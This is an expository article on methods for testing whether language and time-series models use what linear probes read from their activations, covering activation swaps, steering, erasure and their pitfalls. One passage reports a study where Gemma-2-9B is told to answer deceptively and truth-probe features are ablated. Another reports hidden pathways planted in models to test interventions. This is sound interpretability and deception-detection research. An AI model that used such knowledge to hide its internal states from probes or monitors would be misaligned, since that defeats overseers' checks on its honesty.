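In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) shifted a language model's activations to correct its errors. Each prompt assigned a task to each of several names, then asked for the task of one name. When Pythia-1.4B answered wrongly, they shifted its activations away from the chosen answer and towards another, by half the activations' length. In the fully trained model, shifting towards the right answer fixed 241 of 271 errors, and shifting towards the probe's prediction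 fixed 174. A shift of equal length in a random direction fixed only 21, so the direction matters. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that the unedited model may not use this direction, because a large enough shift can change an answer by a route that the model doesn't normally take.

Exchanging activations between inputs gives better evidence on this point than shifting them, because the inserted values come from real inputs. *Represented but Ignored* (2026), a study of how audio models handle tone of voice, therefore uses shifts first and then exchanges.

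### Swapping only the residual

To test whether the model uses what a residual probe reads, a researcher can keep the part of the receiver's activations that the input features predict and replace the rest:

h′ = Ĥ(X_receiver) + R_donor

In the earlier example with prompt length, a 500-token prompt had an activation of 5, a prediction of 6.5 and a residual of −1.5. Suppose the donor has 520 tokens and an activation of 7.28. The regression predicts 6.78, so the donor's residual is 0.5 and the edited activation is 6.5 + 0.5 = 7. Copying the donor's whole activation would give 7.28, and the extra 0.28 comes from the donor's greater length.

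If the donor and receiver have exactly the same features, the regression predicts the same activation for both, and swapping the residual is the same as swapping the whole activation. Most of the control for the features therefore comes from matching, and the regression corrects for small mismatches. Close matching also reduces the error caused by a poor first-stage regression, and makes it less likely that the edit combines a prediction and a residual that never occur together.

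The residual contains everything that the features omit, so a change in output after changing the whole residual doesn't show that the probe's target is responsible. A narrower test swaps only the residual's score along the probe's direction, using donors that differ from the receiver in the target. The control is a swap of equal size in a random direction. If the output moves towards the donor's more often than in the control, the model's later layers respond to the information that the probe reads.

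The opposite edit, Ĥ(X_donor) + R_receiver, uses donors with different features to test whether the activations transmit the effect of the chosen features, which a residual gain cannot show.

Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, ran a similar exchange on models asked to name the emotion in a recording. The models answered correctly 47.4% of the time on average, while a linear probe on the activations at the same position was correct 75.2% of the time. Peng and Nuchged paired recordings that had the same speaker and wording but different emotions. Within each pair, they exchanged the activations' components along four directions that carried readable emotion information but lay outside the directions that directly set the scores of the answer options.

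Exchanging these four directions usually had little effect on the answer compared with exchanging four random ones. Peng and Nuchged also exchanged the whole activation vector to check that an edit at this layer could change the answer. Without this check, a null result might only mean that the edit came too late in the computation.

### What a probe can read from Toto

In *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?*, Mavani, Atri and Ji (2026) compared activations with raw inputs, then tested by exchange whether the model uses one variable. The model, Toto, forecasts measurements from computer systems, such as disk usage or the delay in answering requests. The data came from BOOM, a collection of 2,807 series, which they split five times into separate training, validation and test series, with 500 training series in each split.

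They probed for four labels: cadence (whether the system records at short or medium intervals), metric type (such as a rate or a current level), domain (such as databases or infrastructure), and cardinality (how many related measurements the series contains). They scored the probes by macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each class. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of actual positives it finds).

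| Label | Toto's activations | Best raw-input model | Toto with random weights | Toto with layers shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | 0.766 | 0.633 | 0.547 | 0.567 |
| Metric type | 0.545 | 0.498 | 0.398 | 0.420 |
| Domain | 0.484 | 0.482 | 0.362 | 0.394 |
| Cardinality | 0.471 | 0.961 | 0.250 | 0.428 |

The raw-input models were three neural networks and a set of boosted trees, all trained from scratch on the same stretches of data. For cadence, the probe on Toto's activations beat all four in every split. The random-weights control scored only slightly above a probe trained on shuffled labels (0.486), so most of what the probe could read comes from Toto's training. When Mavani and colleagues compared only series of one domain and metric type, the probe also beat weaker baselines, scoring 0.697 compared with 0.485 for a probe on six summary statistics of the input and 0.586 for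 random weights.

The raw-input models trained on only 500 series, while Toto had already trained on a large collection of such data, so the input may contain just as much information about cadence as Toto's activations. Toto's developers also trained it on internal data that may overlap with BOOM, which makes the source of its advantage even harder to identify.

A more mundane explanation for the cardinality result is that the neural networks had access to the number of measurements in each series, while the probe received activations averaged over all of them, which removes any explicit count. This may not fully explain the result, because the six summary statistics also omit the count and still scored 0.635. Pooling Toto's activations differently might give a much better score.

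All these comparisons are baseline differences, so the near-tie for domain doesn't show that the activations add nothing to the raw input.

### Exchanging activations in Toto and MOMENT

The exchange tested burstiness, not cadence. Burstiness is a series' largest departure from its recent median, relative to its usual variation. Mavani and colleagues chose it because the expected effect is clear. Inserting activations from a series that is about to spike should make the forecast spikier.

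In each split, they took 40 calm series and paired each with two donors, one about to be very bursty and one chosen at random. They blended each donor's activations into the last of Toto's 12 layers:

h′ = (1 − β) h + β h_donor

Mavani and colleagues call these activations "residuals" because they come from the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to. They are not regression residuals, because nothing was subtracted from them.

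The bursty donor raised the burstiness probe's score more than the random donor did in 65.5% of cases, where chance is 50%. But it produced the burstier forecast in only 48% of cases at β = 0.25, 43% at β = 0.5 and 39% at β = 1.

This is weak evidence that Toto ignores burstiness. The probe for future burstiness had an R² of 0.106, no better than the 0.111 from the six input statistics, so the exchange targeted a property that the probe could barely predict from the activations. The random donors also differed from the bursty ones in many other ways. The researchers measured burstiness on the median of 16 sampled forecasts, which will smooth out a spike unless about half the samples have it at the same time. The exchange doesn't show whether Toto uses cadence, the label with the strongest probing result.

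When Mavani and colleagues repeated the test on MOMENT, another time-series model, they improved the choice of donors by matching each bursty donor with a calmer one that had the same number of measurements, similar recent statistics and, where possible, the same labels. The two edited activations differ by β times the difference between the donors' activations. If the donors match on the input features, the parts of their activations predicted from those features cancel, which leaves β times the difference between their residuals. The comparison is therefore close to a residual swap, though only for the features used in the matching.

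The bursty donor raised the probe's score more in 59% of cases overall, and in more than half in every split. But it gave the more accurate forecast in only 41%, 36.5% and 40.5% of cases at the three blends. Accuracy is a poor outcome to use here, because a forecast that correctly became burstier would be less accurate for a series that stayed calm. MOMENT's burstiness probe was also nearly useless, with an R² of 0.015, so better donors would not fix the test.

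### When a probe's weight predicts an effect

It is tempting to read a probe's weight as a forecast of what an intervention would do. If the probe's prediction rises by 2 for each unit of an activation, raising that activation by 1 should raise the output by 2. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, work out when this is right, for linear probes that predict the model's own output. To first order, the actual effect is the edit multiplied by the output's gradient, averaged over prompts. The probe's forecast equals it if three conditions hold:

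- **The slopes agree.** The slope that the probe fits across prompts must equal the output's average slope at each prompt. This is guaranteed if the output is linear in the activations, or if the activations are normally distributed.
- **The edit resembles natural variation.** The edit must change the activations in the same pattern in which they normally vary with the probe's score, or differ only in ways that don't affect the output.
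- **Edit size and sensitivity are unrelated.** A fixed shift satisfies this automatically. Erasing may not, because its size depends on the prompt.

The second condition fails when two activations are identical on real inputs but only one affects the output. The edit raises only one of them, whereas on real inputs they always rise together. Residualising on input features doesn't fix this, because the omitted variable is another activation.

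Guo and colleagues measured the errors using sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that express activations as a sum of a few directions out of thousands. Each direction is called a feature, here meaning a component of the activations rather than a property of the input. In four language models, the median first-order effect of shifting a feature was only 2.8% to 4.6% of the probe's weight. The gradient, which takes one backward pass per prompt to compute, predicted the effects of small shifts almost exactly.

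When single features were erased, the gradient predicted the sign of the effect correctly in 91% to 97% of cases and the probe in 17% to 35%. The probe scored low partly because it read only the last position. It therefore predicted no change for features active only earlier, and Guo and colleagues counted those predictions as wrong. When a feature was shifted by five times its largest recorded activation, the gradient's prediction was usually off by more than half the actual effect.

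### Unregularised probes

A probe can also put most of its weight on directions that hardly affect the output. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, trace this to least squares without a penalty. Along each principal component of the activations, a ridge probe trained on n examples has the weight

w = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

Suppose one component has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the target, and another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the second component dominates the probe's direction. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights are 0.45 and 0.01.

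Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B, using 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999. They swapped two people's scores along a direction and checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed to the donor's. For reference, they also used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction to make these swaps succeed.

| Direction | Error predicting birth year | Error after exchange | Angle to trained direction |
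|---|---|---|---|
| Unregularised probe | 0.07 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Trained on exchanges | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

Exchanging along the unregularised probe's direction left the error at 13.7, the same as making no edit. That probe also predicted worse than ridge on held-out people (0.38 against 0.28), so a careful researcher would have had reason to distrust it. But in a small transformer trained on a simple random process, the unregularised probe predicted held-out data about ten times more accurately than ridge, and editing along its direction still had almost no effect on the output.

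Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by how well interventions work. That advice applies to the final probe, not to the first-stage regression.

### Splitting a truth probe into two parts

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, asked which parts of a probe's direction affect behaviour. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual questions deceptively, and used a probe that still separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features, then ranked the features by alignment with the probe's direction and, separately, by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each one. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

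They then erased sets of 16 features and counted how many answers changed.

| Erased | Answers changed | Relative shift in probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Features the output is most sensitive to | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Erasing the features most aligned with the probe mainly changed the probe's output, while erasing those high in both rankings had more effect on the model's answers. The gap was narrower when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half the data and erased them on the other half. Erasing features high in both rankings then changed 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for features high only in the probe's ranking.

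A probe can still help to find features that matter. Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features by how much each contributed to the probe's score, given how strongly it was active. Erasing them changed 17.6% of answers, and erasing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1%. So the direction affects behaviour, but most answers stay the same without it. The changes also had little to do with honesty. In one test of the features high in both rankings, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

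### Erasing input features from brain-recording models

*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) applies erasure to properties of the input. EEG measures the brain's electrical activity at the scalp, and clinicians have long summarised it with quantities such as the power in each frequency band. The researchers tested 63 of these quantities in three models on five clinical tasks, a total of 945 combinations.

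The researchers first found the layer where a ridge probe predicted the property best. They then projected out the directions that covaried with the property, let the model continue, and measured how much its performance on the task dropped. This resembles putting residual activations back into the network, so it tests whether the model relies on the part of its activations that residualising removes.

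The probe could read the property in 847 of the combinations (89.6%). In 648 of these (68.6% of all combinations), erasing the property lowered performance by a statistically reliable amount, and by more than erasing random directions did. In the other 199 (21.1%), the erasure didn't establish that the model used the property. Some drops were large. In the model CBraMod, erasing a typical frequency-band property lowered the macro-F1 for classifying sleep stages from 0.78 to about 0.48.

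The figure of 648 probably overstates how many separate properties the models use. Many of the 63 properties are strongly correlated, so erasing one also removes much of the information about the others. When the researchers kept only one property from each group with correlations above 0.8, the average effect per family barely changed. The averages therefore don't depend on counting near-duplicates, but this check doesn't show which property in a group the model relies on.

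### How interventions can mislead

Erasing one copy of a piece of information may not change the output, even if the model uses that information, because another copy may remain. Suppose two activations both equal a positive number x, and the output is the larger of the two. Setting either one to zero leaves the output at x, so each looks unused, but setting both to zero makes the output zero. A trained network may have copies in other directions, layers or positions, or in a nonlinear form that a linear eraser does not remove.

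*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that erasing information about the depth of nested brackets caused no drop in accuracy on harder test sequences, although a probe's predictions of depth correlated with the true depth at 0.67. The study concludes that the model doesn't use depth. That may be right, but accuracy would also have held if the model used a copy of the depth information that the erasure missed.

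An edit can push activations outside their normal range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that this is common across many methods, and notes that some experiments multiply activations by as much as 15. Such shifts are sometimes harmless, but they can also trigger computations that the network never performs on real inputs.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured the danger by adding hidden pathways to four language models. These pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so an edit that succeeded only because of them had used the wrong mechanism. Like Emneby and colleagues, they then trained directions to make exchanges succeed. When the planted pathways were of the kinds that push individual units outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of the successful exchanges on a task of choosing "he" or "she"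 worked mainly through those pathways.

Checking that the edited activations look normal doesn't solve this. On the same task, edits that worked through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than edits that worked properly. The problem may be rare in practice, since at most 0.8% of successful edits in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models depended on individual units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B the figure was about 30% in one test, but that test deliberately excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal.

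Suppose an activation h equals 1 on every input and the output is x + 2h. No probe can predict anything from h, because h never varies, but shifting h by 1 raises the output by 2. Of the three directions in the birth-year experiment, the one trained on exchanges steered best and predicted birth year worst. A successful shift therefore shows that the network responds to a direction, but not that the direction normally carries the information.

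*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) studies models that mention possible answers while reasoning. Its first intervention failed a check of the experimental apparatus, so the researchers drew no conclusion from it. In a second, exploratory test, swapping activations had a large effect on which answer the model mentioned next, but the eventual answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. The researchers did not conclude that swapping has no effect on the eventual answer, because they had not decided beforehand how small an effect would count as none.

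A more convincing null result would need that threshold, a confidence interval that excludes any larger effect, and evidence that another edit at the same place changes the output. Even then, the result would apply only to the directions, layers, positions and inputs tested, and the model could still use the same information elsewhere.
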